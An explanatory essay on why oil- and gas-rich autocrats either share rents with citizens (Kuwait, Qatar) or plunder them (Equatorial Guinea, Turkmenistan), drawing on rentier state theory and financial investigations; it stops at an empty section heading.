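# Why some resource-rich autocrats share widely and others plunder

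## Resource rents and two opposite predictions about rulers

An autocrat is a ruler whom citizens cannot vote out. Several autocrats govern countries that live on oil and gas exports, and they use the money very differently. The rulers of Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens free health care and schooling, government jobs and subsidies. In Equatorial Guinea, Turkmenistan and Angola, rulers and the people close to them have kept much of the money while most of the population stayed poor. Scholars have argued for decades about what oil money does to a government, and their two main lines of theory give opposite answers. The same question would arise if one person controlled an AI system that could do nearly all of a country's work, since that person could also draw a large income without needing much labor from the population.

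### What a barrel of oil earns

In economics, rent is income from a resource beyond the cost of extracting it. Kuwaiti crude, for example, sold for an average of $84.40 a barrel in the fiscal year that ended in March 2024, according to figures from the consultancy AlShall reported by Zawya. Producing a barrel cost $12.06, according to finance ministry figures in Times Kuwait's *Kuwait witnesses sharp rise in oil production costs*.

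$84.40 (price) − $12.06 (cost of extraction) = $72.34 (rent)

Kuwait produced about 2.65 million barrels a day that year. If every barrel had sold at the average price, the rent would have been roughly $70 billion. Our World in Data explains that the World Bank estimates national rents the same way, multiplying the quantity extracted by the difference between the price and the average cost of production.

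Most of the price of Saudi oil in 2024 was rent, whether or not capital investment is counted as a cost. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, spent about $3.53 a barrel on production and exploration that year and about $8.3 more on capital investment, Zawya (2025) reported. Saudi Aramco's *Annual Report 2025* gives an average selling price of $80.2 a barrel for 2024. That leaves rent of about $77 a barrel before capital investment is subtracted and $68 after.

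World buyers set that price, and nobody in Kuwait has to work harder when it rises. The rent also changes by a larger percentage than the price, because extraction costs stay roughly the same. By December 2025 Kuwaiti crude averaged only about $61.3 a barrel, according to GulfBase (2026). If extraction cost the $13.7 a barrel that the finance ministry had budgeted for 2024/25, the rent was about $48. The price had fallen by 27 percent and the rent by 34 percent.

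### Why the money goes to the government

In most oil-exporting countries the state owns what lies underground. Ross (2012) writes in *The Political Economy of Petroleum Wealth in Low-Income Countries* that such governments live by selling state-owned assets rather than by taxing citizens. They collect the money through state oil companies, export taxes and taxes on foreign producers. The money can arrive very fast. In Equatorial Guinea, for example, government spending rose by 800 percent between 2001 and 2009.

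Very few people handle oil money before it reaches the government. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, estimated that 2 to 3 percent of the labor force in the Arab oil states produced and distributed the oil, which made up 60 to 80 percent of the economy and more than 90 percent of government revenue. By contrast, thousands of growers produce farm exports and receive the income, so a government that wants a share has to take it from them.

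A ruler with oil can mostly skip that step, because he can pay soldiers and clerks without asking anyone at home for money. Daoud's *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy* puts taxes in the Gulf states at less than 5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year), against about 25 percent in advanced economies. He does need a working oilfield, foreign buyers and a safe route for the tankers, since oil that cannot leave port earns no rent, however high the price. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, rose from $59.96 in early January 2026 to $118.35 at the end of March, according to Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 2.07% to Settle at $96.57* (2026). Kuwait and Qatar could not take full advantage, because the effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz had forced them to cut exports from the start of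 March, as Argus Media reported.

A rentier state lives mainly on rent from abroad rather than on taxes. Economists in the early twentieth century used the phrase for European countries that lent money overseas. The economist Hussein Mahdavy gave it its present meaning in 1970, applying it to states that receive large rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments". Beblawi, an Egyptian economist who later became prime minister, added that rent must dominate the economy, that few people generate it and that the government is its main recipient. Foreign rent can sustain a state that produces very little, whereas domestic rent depends on productive tenants, so a country cannot live on it alone. The rent usually comes from oil, but Daoud also counts foreign aid, Suez Canal fees, land sales and the income of state investment funds.

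### Telling generosity from plunder

A generous regime is an autocracy that spends a large part of its rent on benefits open to most citizens. In a predatory regime, or kleptocracy, the ruler and his close circle keep most of the rent while public services stay poor.

Political scientists who study such spending distinguish public goods, which reach everyone (such as clean water, basic schooling and disease control), from private goods, which only chosen supporters receive (such as contracts, money and posts). Generous rulers hand out plenty of private goods too. In the early 1950s Kuwait's ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, had the state buy land from notable families at prices that, as Beblawi notes, bore little relation to the market. Corruption at the top is therefore not enough to show that a regime is predatory, and one also has to look at what ordinary citizens get.

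The best first check is whether a family with no connections can see a doctor and whether its children can finish secondary school, at little or no cost. Public jobs are a more ambiguous sign. The Iraqi government employs about 40 percent of the workforce and pays roughly twice what private firms do, which Daoud describes as a blunt way of handing out oil income. Such jobs spread the rent widely when they are open to most citizens, but officials can also reserve them for loyalists, which makes them private goods. Subsidies on fuel or electricity reach nearly every household, though the households that use the most receive the most.

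Child mortality is probably the best single measure of how widely a ruler shares rents, because it depends on water, food and clinics, and a ruler cannot lower it by looking after only his friends. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) uses it to compare Oman, where child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 by 2010, with Equatorial Guinea, where infant deaths were still 109 per 1,000 with similar rents per head.

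The remaining sign is money held privately by rulers and their relatives, which is the most direct evidence of plunder but also the hardest to get. Ross describes in his 2012 paper how governments often work with oil companies to conceal payments and use state companies to hide both revenue and spending. A ruler with no known fortune may therefore still have a hidden one.

The definition of a generous regime refers to citizens because Gulf governments withhold many benefits from the foreigners who live and work there. Kuwait's government has planned fuel price rises that only expatriates would pay. Because these foreigners are not citizens, rent per citizen (a country's yearly oil and gas rent divided by its number of citizens) can be far higher than rent per head, which divides the same money among all residents.

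### Why income per head misleads

GDP per head, the usual measure of a country's wealth, is a poor measure of how people live in an oil state. In a hypothetical country of one million people, each person earns $500 a year from farming and trade. Foreign companies then find oil that yields $8 billion a year in rent, which raises GDP per head to $8,500. If the ruler's circle keeps all the rent, everyone else still earns $500, even though the country now looks comfortably middle-income by GDP per head.

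The same problem has confused research on whether oil helps or harms public welfare. Most statistical studies find that countries with large resource rents do worse on health and education. But most of them hold GDP per head constant, and Eibl and Hertog explain that this biases the results against oil states because oil itself raises GDP. The studies end up comparing a newly rich oil state with a country that reached the same income through industry and trade, and which probably built its schools and hospitals along the way. A fairer comparison would be with the same country without its oil, which nobody can observe. The few studies that control only for conditions before the oil arrived find that resources improve human development on average.

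Even a sound estimate of the average effect could miss large differences between countries. If oil money paid for hospitals in half of them and for palaces in the rest, the average effect might be near zero without matching the effect in any country.

### Two predictions

Rentier state theory grew out of research on the Middle East, by Mahdavy and then by Beblawi, Chatelus and Luciani in *The Rentier State*. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl later made a similar case about Venezuela, which was a democracy at the time. These writers expect governments with oil money to use it for mass co-optation, which means winning the wider population's acquiescence with welfare, jobs or subsidies.

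Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, separates three mechanisms that case studies tend to run together, two of which concern the government's budget. The "taxation effect" is that people who pay no tax are less likely to demand a say in how the government spends, and the "spending effect" is that patronage dampens the demands that remain. The evidence on taxation is mixed. Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants, while John Waterbury argued that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but no pressure for democracy.

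The spending argument matters more for welfare. Rentier theorists say that oil-rich rulers hand out benefits, but Eibl and Hertog point out that these theorists never explain in any detail why a ruler would choose to. Many of the theorists' cases came from the Gulf, where governments did spend generously, so it was easy to assume that oil money automatically leads to welfare spending.

Scholars who build formal models of such rulers, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson and the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, expect them to neglect their people. One reason is that a ruler who collects little tax gains little revenue when his people produce more. Suppose clinics and schools cost $1 million and eventually raise output by $6 million. A government that taxes a quarter of output gets back $1.5 million, a gain of $500,000. A government that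 taxes 5 percent gets back $300,000, a loss of $700,000. An oil-rich ruler could raise taxes, but he would have to build a tax service and annoy people who currently leave him alone, for income he does not need.

The rest of the reasoning is that healthy and educated people are better able to organize, and they may organize against the ruler. On this view, a new secondary school costs him money now and could make him more likely to lose power later.

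Both camps assume a ruler who wants to stay in power and keep as much of the money as he safely can. A simple calculation shows how this can lead him either to share the money or to plunder it. Suppose the rent is $10 billion a year, and the ruler keeps whatever he doesn't spend on welfare, provided he survives the year in office.

| Situation | Policy | Chance of survival | Expected take |
|---|---|---|---|
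| Restless population | Keeps everything | 60% | $6.0 billion |
| Restless population | Spends $3 billion on welfare | 90% | $6.3 billion |
| Quiet population | Keeps everything | 90% | $9.0 billion |
| Quiet population | Spends $3 billion on welfare | 92% | $6.4 billion |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them much. A purely selfish ruler pays for hospitals when the population is restless and pockets the money when it is quiet. If schooling made people more dangerous to him, spending on it would lower his chance of survival, giving him even more reason to neglect them. Whether schooling has that effect is disputed. Eibl and Hertog cite work by Agustina Paglayan which suggests that governments can use schools to teach political compliance.

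Neither prediction depends on the ruler being kind or cruel. Character may still matter, and Beblawi credits Kuwait's early sharing to a decision by the "shrewd" Sheikh Abdullah. But if nearly all of these rulers want power and money, the reason some share and others do not must lie in their circumstances or in how they interpret them.

### Sharing wealth is not sharing power

Citizens can have free hospitals and government salaries without any say in who rules, which may be why welfare appeals to rulers. Daoud writes that "it's easier to give up money than power." Eibl and Hertog argue that threatened rulers with oil prefer welfare to political liberalization because they can afford the benefits and keep control of policy.

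Evidence about democracy does not show how well a government provides for its people. In 2001, Ross studied 113 states to test whether oil makes governments less democratic. Even if it does, those governments may provide excellent clinics or none at all. The distinction between sharing wealth and sharing power also matters to the people who receive benefits, because without a share of power they cannot vote to defend them.

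Researchers have offered four main explanations of why some resource-rich autocrats share the money and others keep it. The simplest is that a ruler with few citizens and large rents can make every citizen comfortable and still be enormously rich. The second is that a ruler who can survive with a small group of backers will find it cheaper to pay them privately than to serve the whole country. The third is that rulers turn to welfare when an organized mass movement threatens to take over the central government. The fourth is that a ruler who expects to stay in power for decades and leave the country to his son has more reason to look after it than one who may soon be in exile.

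## How Kuwait and Qatar share with their citizens

In Kuwait and Qatar, oil and gas money reaches citizens mainly as government salaries, cheap power and fuel, housing, and free clinics and schools. Most residents are foreign workers, who get little of it. Well-connected citizens get more than others, but a Kuwaiti or Qatari family with no connections can still count on medical care, schooling and usually a government salary.

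### From Kuwait's oil to its households

The state-owned Kuwait Petroleum Corporation controls the country's oil from the well to the petrol pump. According to the International Monetary Fund's *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), the government took in 19.4 billion dinars (about $63 billion) from oil in the fiscal year to March 2025, compared with 0.6 billion dinars from taxes and fees.

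Kuwait also has a large investment income, which its budget leaves out. The Kuwait Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, invests past oil surpluses, and its holdings were worth an estimated 640 percent of GDP, or about $1 trillion, at the end of 2025. The IMF estimates that they earned 12.9 billion dinars in 2024/25, two-thirds as much as oil. This is why the government reported a deficit of about 1.1 billion dinars that year while the state as a whole took in 13.6 billion more than it spent.

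Most of what citizens receive comes as pay. About 80 percent of employed Kuwaitis work for the government, which offers shorter hours, safer jobs and wages 40 to 60 percent higher than comparable private work. Their salaries are therefore partly payment for work and partly a share of the oil money. If the premium is 50 percent, a third of each salary is more than a private employer would pay. The government's wage bill, including allowances, exceeds 31 percent of GDP, among the highest shares in the world. Basic pay has not changed for decades, so ministries have added allowances instead. There are now about 60 types, and they make up as much as 70 percent of some salaries. Promotion depends more on years served than on performance.

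Energy subsidies cost another 7 percent of GDP in 2024. The electricity ministry buys fuel from the oil company at close to world prices, sells power far below cost and often fails to collect what customers owe. The oil ministry likewise pays the export price for petrol and sells it at a lower, regulated price.

Housing costs the Kuwaiti state about 4 percent of GDP a year. The government owns around 95 percent of the land and largely bars private developers from building homes for sale to Kuwaitis. Citizens also cannot get mortgages from banks. Instead, they apply to the state for a plot or a house, and the state-owned Kuwait Credit Bank lends to them without interest. More than 105,000 families are waiting. The government has announced projects for 185,000 homes, but the first phase will provide only 5,000. Direct social benefits are small by comparison, at 0.8 billion dinars out of 23.2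 billion in total spending.

Wages, energy and housing together come to about 42 percent of Kuwait's GDP, or roughly $67 billion a year, which is close to the country's entire oil rent of roughly $70 billion in the year to March 2024. The comparison overstates the government's generosity because teachers and nurses do useful work for their pay, foreigners and businesses use some of the cheap power, and part of the housing cost is income the state gives up by not selling land. But even if only half of the $67 billion were a real transfer to citizens, that would equal nearly half the oil rent.

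### Qatar's gas income

Qatar depends mainly on natural gas. The state company QatarEnergy cools it into liquefied natural gas (LNG) so that tankers can carry it. The government expected oil and gas to supply 154 billion of its 197 billion riyals in revenue in 2025, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Executive Summary The Second Quarter of 2025* (2025). For 2026 it planned to spend 220.8 billion riyals (about $61 billion), including 69.5 billion on salaries, according to the Government Communications Office's *His Highness the Amir Approves 2026 General Budget* (2025). Some of those salaries go to foreign staff. Qatar's sovereign fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, holds assets abroad.

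Gengler, Shockley and Ewers (2019), in *Refinancing the Rentier State*, list the main benefits of being a Qatari citizen:

- free education
- free health care
- free water and electricity
- land allotments
- government job opportunities
- marriage allowances
- social allowances
- freedom from most taxes

Most working Qataris hold state jobs, and the IMF (2025) has recommended getting more of them into private firms. It also wants domestic energy prices to match export prices. Qatar could export some of the gas its power stations burn, so free electricity costs the state income even though no payment appears in the budget.

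Health results are good in both countries. UN estimates put deaths before the age of five at fewer than 10 per 1,000 births, similar to the level Oman had reached by 2010. But the IMF finds that Kuwait's education results trail those of its Gulf neighbors and of other countries with similar incomes, despite the enormous wage bill.

### How the sharing began

Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946. Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, who became ruler in 1950, spread the income quickly, partly by overpaying for land. The state bought property in and around the old town, cleared much of it for roads and offices, and offered residents cheap plots in new suburbs. If the state paid a merchant $50,000 for a plot worth $10,000, for example, $40,000 would be a gift, though the accounts would record the full amount as a land purchase.

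The government's land purchases favored people who already owned land and those who learned of the plans early enough to buy first. Many of the largest sellers came from the merchant families whose money earlier rulers had relied on. Over the same decade, as Arab nationalist movements were winning supporters, the government opened free schools and hospitals and hired citizens in large numbers.

Qatar was slower to share its oil income. It began exporting oil at the end of 1949, but the ruling family kept a large part of the early income. Gengler and colleagues note that a third of Gulf oil revenues went to the ruling families' "privy purse" under British administration. Benefits for ordinary Qataris widened in the 1970s, when oil prices jumped and a new emir took power.

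They grew again after the country began shipping LNG at the end of 1996. By 2010 Qatar was the world's largest LNG exporter, and in 2011 the emir raised the basic pay of Qatari civil servants by 60 percent. The timing suggests that higher income made more sharing possible, but it does not explain why the emir chose to share, since he could have kept the extra gas money for his family.

### Who gets less

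Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population. The IMF counts 3.19 million residents, and Gengler and colleagues put the number of citizens at around 350,000. In Kuwait, foreigners are roughly seven in ten of the 5.1 million residents. They do most of the private sector's work, but they have no claim to a land allotment, an interest-free housing loan or a marriage allowance. Many rent apartments in Kuwait's commercial districts, while citizens wait for villas. Foreigners do benefit from cheap petrol and power.

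Private firms can hire foreigners for much less than a Kuwaiti would earn at a ministry, so few citizens want private jobs and few firms want to employ citizens. Excluding foreigners from state benefits also makes citizenship valuable, and a government that can revoke citizenship can take those benefits away.

Citizens do not receive equal shares either. Gengler and colleagues describe a pyramid with the ruling family at the top. They cite studies suggesting that Gulf ruling families may still receive about a third of oil revenue, though no government publishes the figures needed to check this. Below the ruling family, well-connected families have the best access to contracts, senior posts and valuable land. Other citizens depend on junior government jobs, free services and cheap utilities.

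In a comparison by the same researchers, household incomes reported by citizens varied more in Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates than in Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia, the Gulf monarchies with less oil and gas wealth per citizen. Larger rents raised average incomes but also left room for wider gaps between citizens. Government hiring adds to the inequality because it has tended to favor older men over women and the young.

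### Which benefits Qataris would keep

If some benefits depend on connections, citizens might care most about the ones they are sure to get. Gengler and colleagues tested this in early 2016, when oil had fallen to about $27 a barrel and Qatar faced its first budget deficit in more than a decade. They interviewed a nationally representative sample of 812 Qatari citizens by mobile phone. About 54 percent of those they approached took part.

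The researchers asked respondents to imagine that the state had to cut spending, then read out two pairs of benefits and asked which pair they would rather keep. One choice might be between free electricity plus government job opportunities and free health care plus no taxes. The researchers forced a choice because people used to ample benefits are likely to call all of them essential when asked directly how much each one matters. Each person chose three times, giving up to 2,436 choices in total.

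A computer paired the benefits at random, so pairs with free education differed from pairs without it, on average, only in that respect. Any difference in how often people chose them therefore measures how much they valued free education. Pairing the benefits also let people favor something without having to admit it directly.

| Benefit | Effect on the chance of choosing a pair that includes it |
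|---|---|
| Free education | +13 percentage points |
| Free health care | +9 |
| Free water and electricity | +8 |
| Government job opportunities | +4 |
| Land allotment | 0 |
| Social allowance | −6 |
| No taxes | −9 |
| Marriage allowance | −18 |

A second experiment used the same method to test which areas of government spending respondents thought deserved priority. Including health in a pair of areas raised the chance of respondents choosing that pair by 18 percentage points, and education raised it by 17. Social insurance, infrastructure and defense made little difference. Culture and international investment each lowered the chance by about 10 points, and involvement in foreign crises, at the time in places such as Libya and Syria, lowered it by 24.

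Gengler and colleagues conclude that services open to everyone do more than private favors to uphold the bargain between ruler and citizens. A land allotment can be worth a great deal, but getting one in Qatar involves appealing to the royal court, and many applicants are disappointed. Free schooling, by contrast, is available to every Qatari child.

The results fit that explanation, but they also fit simpler ones. Education and health care may rank highest because they matter most to people, regardless of who else receives them. Marriage allowances are no use to someone who is already married. "Government job opportunities" may sound unimportant to someone who already has a government job, and the small positive effect could be due to chance. The negative numbers mean only that people preferred other things, since the design didn't let them keep everything.

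Freedom from tax is central to rentier state theory, yet it ranked near the bottom in the experiments. Gengler and colleagues suggest that taxes may be too unfamiliar for Qataris to judge what they would cost. A ruler worried about unrest also needs to know which losses people would protest, but the experiments measure what people would rather keep.

### Salaries during the 2026 war

The Iran war soon showed what Qatar's government would protect when money ran short. The effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026 blocked most exports, and Iranian attacks knocked out 17 percent of the country's LNG capacity, according to Maher and Abouhassira's *Qatar budget deficit hits $2.83bln as oil, gas revenue drops* (2026). The government ran a deficit of QAR 21.2 billion in the second quarter, according to Qatar News Agency's *State Budget Posts QAR 21.2 Billion Deficit in Q2 2026* (2026).

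| Qatar's budget (billion riyals) | Revenue | Spending | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 59.8 | 60.6 | 0.8 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 37.8 | 48.1 | 10.3 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 25.6 | 46.8 | 21.2 |

Revenue in the second quarter was less than half what it had been a year earlier, but Qatar's government still paid 17.6 billion riyals in salaries, slightly more than a quarter of the amount budgeted for the whole year. Total spending was about 8 billion riyals below a quarter of the annual plan, and major capital projects accounted for roughly 7 billion of the gap. According to Euronews' *Qatar's budget deficit more than doubles amid LNG disruption* (2026), the government said its cuts to operating spending excluded salaries and capital projects, so the projects may just have been running late.

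In the third quarter, Qatar's oil and gas brought in only 10.7 billion riyals, 75 percent less than a year before and well short of a normal quarter's salaries. The deficit for the first nine months reached 54.3 billion riyals (about $15 billion), according to Haberler's *Katar bütçesi Hürmüz kriziyle ilk 9 ayda 54,3 milyar riyal açık verdi* (2026).

Exports have since recovered somewhat. Shipments were projected to reach 3.3 million tonnes in November, roughly half of what Qatar could export in a month before the attacks (Rahman, 2026, *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began*). On December 5 the energy minister said the damaged LNG plants would restart by mid-2029, ahead of schedule (Cabral, 2026, *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*).

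Kuwait ran a deficit of about 7.1 billion dinars in the year to March 2026, according to Zawya's *Kuwait reports deficit of $23.09bln in FY 2025-2026, finance ministry says* (2026). The deficit had been about 1.1 billion the year before, and the IMF had forecast 4.2 billion. The strait was closed for only the last month of that fiscal year, so most of the war's cost will fall in the current year. By November several economic indicators were at or near prewar levels, according to a National Bank of Kuwait study covered in Al-Anba's *الوطني الاقتصاد الكويتي يتعافى من الضغوط المبدئية المرتبطة بالصراع* (2026).

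The Kuwaiti government was already trying to limit the cost of benefits before the war. It was working on energy subsidy reforms and new taxes, and in January 2026 its Civil Service Council approved a plan to link allowances to performance. It could also borrow to pay for benefits. In March 2025, less than a year after the emir suspended parliament, a law let the government issue debt for the first time since 2017.

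MEED's *Kuwait ends ban on borrowing from wealth fund* (September 2026) reported a decree allowing Kuwait's treasury to borrow, within strict caps, from the Future Generations Fund, the long-term savings part of the country's sovereign fund. The sovereign fund holds an estimated $1 trillion, enough to cover more than 40 deficits the size of last year's, so for now the caps limit the government more than any shortage of money does.

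## How rulers divert the money in Equatorial Guinea, Turkmenistan and Angola

The rulers of these three countries have diverted oil and gas money in different ways. In Equatorial Guinea, one family has signing authority over the oil income and owns many of the companies that profit from it. Turkmenistan's first president kept gas revenue in foreign accounts he controlled and spent much of it on monuments. In Angola, the state oil company spent public money outside the budget, while ministers, generals and the president's children grew rich from its contracts and shares. A theory that explains why one family takes the money may not explain why a ruling party lets so many of its senior members take it.

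### The family that signs for Equatorial Guinea's oil

Teodoro Obiang has been president of Equatorial Guinea since 1979, when he overthrew and executed his uncle. American companies began investing heavily in the country's offshore fields in the late 1990s. The best evidence of what happened to their payments comes from the records of Riggs Bank in Washington, which US Senate staff subpoenaed and described in the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Money Laundering and Foreign Corruption* (2004). Between 1995 and 2004 Riggs ran more than 60 accounts and certificates of deposit for Equatorial Guinea's government, its officials and their relatives. By 2003 the country was the bank's largest customer, with deposits of $400 million to $700 million.

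Oil companies, mainly ExxonMobil, paid Equatorial Guinea's government through an account that Riggs Bank opened in January 1996. Withdrawals required the president's signature and a second from either his son Gabriel, the minister of mines, or his nephew, who ran the treasury. Nobody outside the family could approve or block a payment. The government also had investment accounts at Riggs, which at times held as much as $500 million in total, and the president could withdraw from most of these on his signature alone.

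Most of the money in the oil account went to the regional central bank and paid the government's bills. But the investigators also found transfers of more than $35 million to two companies that Riggs knew nothing about and that had accounts in countries with strict bank secrecy. The investigators had reason to believe that the president owned at least part of one of the companies. When Riggs asked him about them in 2004, he would say only that the transfers were authorized.

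Riggs also accepted cash for Otong, a shell company in the Bahamas that the bank had helped the president set up. Between April 2000 and April 2002, the bank took six cash deposits totaling $11.5 million. A bank employee remembered the account manager bringing in the cash by suitcase at least twice. The two largest deposits were $3 million each, which weighs nearly 60 pounds in hundred-dollar bills.

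The account manager told regulators that the president had closed bank accounts in Europe and kept the proceeds in cash to avoid calls from people selling investments, but he wrote in the bank's files that the money came from selling properties in Spain and France. Riggs also filed reports with the US government that described Otong as a timber exporter. Regulators fined the bank $25 million in 2004, partly because of those reports. Riggs pleaded guilty in 2005 to failing to report suspicious transactions, and the US Department of Justice described "significant mishandling" of the Equatorial Guinea accounts.

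The transfers to the two companies and the cash paid into accounts controlled by the president and his wife came to about $48 million, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions that the government kept at Riggs. The family also made money without withdrawing it from the treasury, through companies it owned in most of the industries that were growing with the oil boom.

| Company | Who controlled it | Business |
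|---|---|---|
| Abayak | The president | Construction, building imports and property, possibly as the country's only construction company |
| Grupo Sofana | His eldest son | Timber, with exclusive rights to cut and export it |
| Sonavi | His brother, for a time the head of national security | Security guards, with a monopoly according to what some oil companies heard |
| GEOGAM | Abayak (75 percent) and the government (25 percent) | Stakes in a gas plant and a methanol plant |

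GEOGAM was officially a state company, but one of its representatives told the oil company Marathon in 2003 that the president's company owned 75 percent of it and the government 25 percent. GEOGAM owned 20 percent of the gas plant, so if those figures are right, the president's company had an indirect stake of 15 percent in the plant and the government only 5 percent. Income from a private stake like this never passes through the treasury, so an honest audit of the government's accounts would not find it. The Riggs account manager wrote in 2001 that the president also owned the country's only two supermarkets and its largest hotels.

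A president who owns a construction company has a reason to favor building over other kinds of spending. His company can profit if the state spends $100 million on a conference center, but not if it spends the money on nurses' pay.

### The president's son in American and French courts

Cases against the president's eldest son, Teodoro Nguema Obiang Mangue (known as Teodorin), show how much of this money one member of the family could spend. He was forestry minister and is now vice president. US prosecutors said he had acquired more than $300 million in assets on an official salary of under $100,000 a year. They sued to seize his mansion in Malibu, a private jet and a collection of Michael Jackson memorabilia. In a 2014 settlement, he agreed to give up the mansion, a Ferrari and part of the collection, but kept the jet. In 2021 the Justice Department assigned $26.6 million from the settlement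 to vaccines and medicines for Equatorial Guinea, sending the money through the United Nations and a medical charity instead of the government.

The French case went further and ended in a criminal conviction. A Paris court found Teodorin guilty in 2017 of laundering the proceeds of embezzlement and corruption. An appeal court upheld the verdict in 2020, and France's highest court made it final in July 2021. He received a three-year suspended prison sentence and a €30 million fine. The courts also confiscated his French property, worth an estimated €150 million according to allAfrica's *Biens mal acquis* (2026).

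Most of that value is in one building on avenue Foch, near the Arc de Triomphe. It covers nearly 4,000 square meters, contains about 15 apartments and is worth roughly €100 million, according to *Biens mal acquis* (Amoussou, 2026). The French agency that manages confiscated assets began looking for buyers in June 2026. A 2021 French law requires the proceeds to benefit the people of Equatorial Guinea.

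The government of Equatorial Guinea has spent years trying to keep the building. It first argued that the building housed its embassy, so France could not touch it. French courts and the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, rejected that argument. In 2022 the government brought a second case there, arguing that France should return the building under the UN convention against corruption, which provides for returning stolen assets to the country they came from. In September 2025 the court refused to order France to hand the building back while the case continued, because Equatorial Guinea had not shown a "plausible right" to it, Courthouse News reported.

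The French courts still planned to sell the building in October 2026, although they were due to hear Equatorial Guinea's appeals in January and April, according to Africa Intelligence's *Malabo's new legal strategy in ill-gotten gains case* (2026). President Obiang then asked French President Emmanuel Macron to intervene, and in mid-November his government was still trying to stop the sale.

The dispute is evidence of how the regime works. Equatorial Guinea has used its diplomats and lawyers to defend the vice president's house as if it belonged to the nation. A government that wanted to recover stolen public money would have little reason to oppose the conviction of the person who stole it.

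### What was left for clinics and schools

Between 1997 and 2002, Equatorial Guinea spent just over 1 percent of its budget on health, the lowest share among nine African countries that the IMF surveyed. The figure comes from a magazine article that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations quoted. In *Manna from Heaven?* (2017), Human Rights Watch calculated that the government had spent 2 to 3 percent of its budget on health and education in 2008 and 2011, the years with usable data, and around 80 percent on large infrastructure projects. More than half the population had no safe drinking water close to home, a share that had not improved since 1995.

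Some of the infrastructure was useful, since the country had few paved roads before the oil boom, and better roads and power lines can help poor households. But the government also built a new capital in the rainforest, first called Oyala and later Ciudad de la Paz, with a luxury hotel and a university, while existing towns lacked piped water. Human Rights Watch found that senior officials had stakes in companies that won public building contracts. The projects therefore let the ruling family and its allies take a share of the budget in a way that looked legal, and the government could present the results as development.

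### Turkmenistan's presidential fund

Saparmurat Niyazov ran Turkmenistan from the last years of the Soviet Union until his sudden death in December 2006. Like Obiang, he personally controlled export revenue, but the evidence points less to a family business than to a fund he could spend however he liked. The main source is *It's a Gas* (2006), a report by Global Witness, a British organization that investigates natural resources and corruption. Its researchers obtained a contract for gas sales to Ukraine that required the buyer to pay into an account of Turkmenistan's central bank at Deutsche Bank in Frankfurt. Well-informed sources told them how the government divided the money.

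| Where foreign-currency gas revenue went | Share | Amount on sales of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Exchange Reserve Fund | 50% | $1 billion |
| Oil and Gas Development Fund | 25% | $500 million |
| Back into the gas industry | 25% | $500 million |
| National budget | 0% | $0 |

Turkmenistan expected to earn a little over $2 billion from gas in 2006, but if the sources were right, almost none of it would enter the budget that parliament approved. The reserve fund also took 30 percent of revenue from oil and cotton. Niyazov chaired the development fund, and several people in international finance said that he alone controlled the reserve fund, which insiders called "the presidential fund".

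Global Witness' most detailed account came from Khudaiberdy Orazov, who chaired the central bank until 1999 and later led an opposition party from exile. He had an obvious reason to make Niyazov look bad, but much of his account has independent support. A source at an international financial institution gave a similar figure for the money at Deutsche Bank, about $1.8 billion, and the IMF had found that 75 to 80 percent of central government operations took place outside the main budget. Estimates of the total Niyazov controlled abroad exceeded $3 billion. Deutsche Bank refused to confirm that the reserve fund's account existed, according to GlobalCapital's *Deutsche Bank under renewed pressure on Turkmen loans*, and Global Witness did not accuse the bank of breaking the law.

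Some of the value of the gas disappeared before any payment reached Frankfurt. The gas travelled to Ukraine through Russian pipelines, and a series of little-known trading companies handled the transport. One of them, Eural Trans Gas, was set up in Hungary in late 2002 with $12,000 in capital. The next day it won a contract to move Turkmen gas to Ukraine, for which it would receive gas worth up to $1 billion on European markets. Its early shareholders included an out-of-work Romanian actress who said she had taken part to pay her phone bill. The case shows how easily money could be lost along the way, but Global Witness could not find out who ultimately received the profits or whether Turkmen officials were among them.

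Ukraine also paid for much of the gas with goods, which are easy to overprice. In one deal, Turkmenistan, a desert country, accepted 12 million pairs of galoshes, about three pairs per person.

### Monuments, hotels and prison sentences

Niyazov spent heavily on his capital, Ashgabat. Global Witness calculated from press reports that two of the many construction companies working there had received announced contracts worth more than $3.5 billion since independence in 1991. The projects included a presidential palace, marble apartment blocks and a museum with a wing about Niyazov's achievements. Each ministry also had its own small hotel, and 25 of these stood side by side, mostly empty. A financial official said that ministers held money for Niyazov and could use a small percentage of it, which they usually spent on buildings.

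Ministers had no secure claim to that percentage, because Niyazov could take back whatever he had allowed someone else to have. In 2005 alone, Turkmen courts sentenced the deputy prime minister for oil and gas to 25 years in prison, the head of the gas trading body to 25 years and the head of the state oil company to 24. In Equatorial Guinea, by contrast, the president's relatives have held senior posts for decades and built up businesses of their own.

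He seems to have valued secrecy more than recovering some of the money. In 2002 about $41 million disappeared from the central bank, and Russian prosecutors put two suspects on trial in Moscow. Turkmen officials did not supply the transfer records or show where $20 million of the missing money had come from. The court could not establish that anyone had stolen it from the state, and about $20 million never came back.

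Citizens received some benefits, including free water, gas and salt, but public services got much worse. In 2004 Niyazov ordered conscript soldiers to replace thousands of nurses. He also suggested closing every hospital outside Ashgabat, although only about a tenth of the population lived there. "If people are ill, they can come to Ashgabat," he said. Some provincial hospitals stayed open anyway. The government cut compulsory schooling from eleven years to nine and removed thousands of university places. In early 2006 it reduced or abolished the pensions of about 400,000 people, roughly 100,000 of whom lost their entire pension. The foreign ministry called reports of the cuts distorted, but several sources inside the country confirmed them.

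These cuts came while gas income was rising, so a shortage of money does not explain them well. Niyazov's government could have paid for the nurses and pensions from the reserve fund but kept spending on monuments instead.

### The Berdimuhamedow family and the missing statistics

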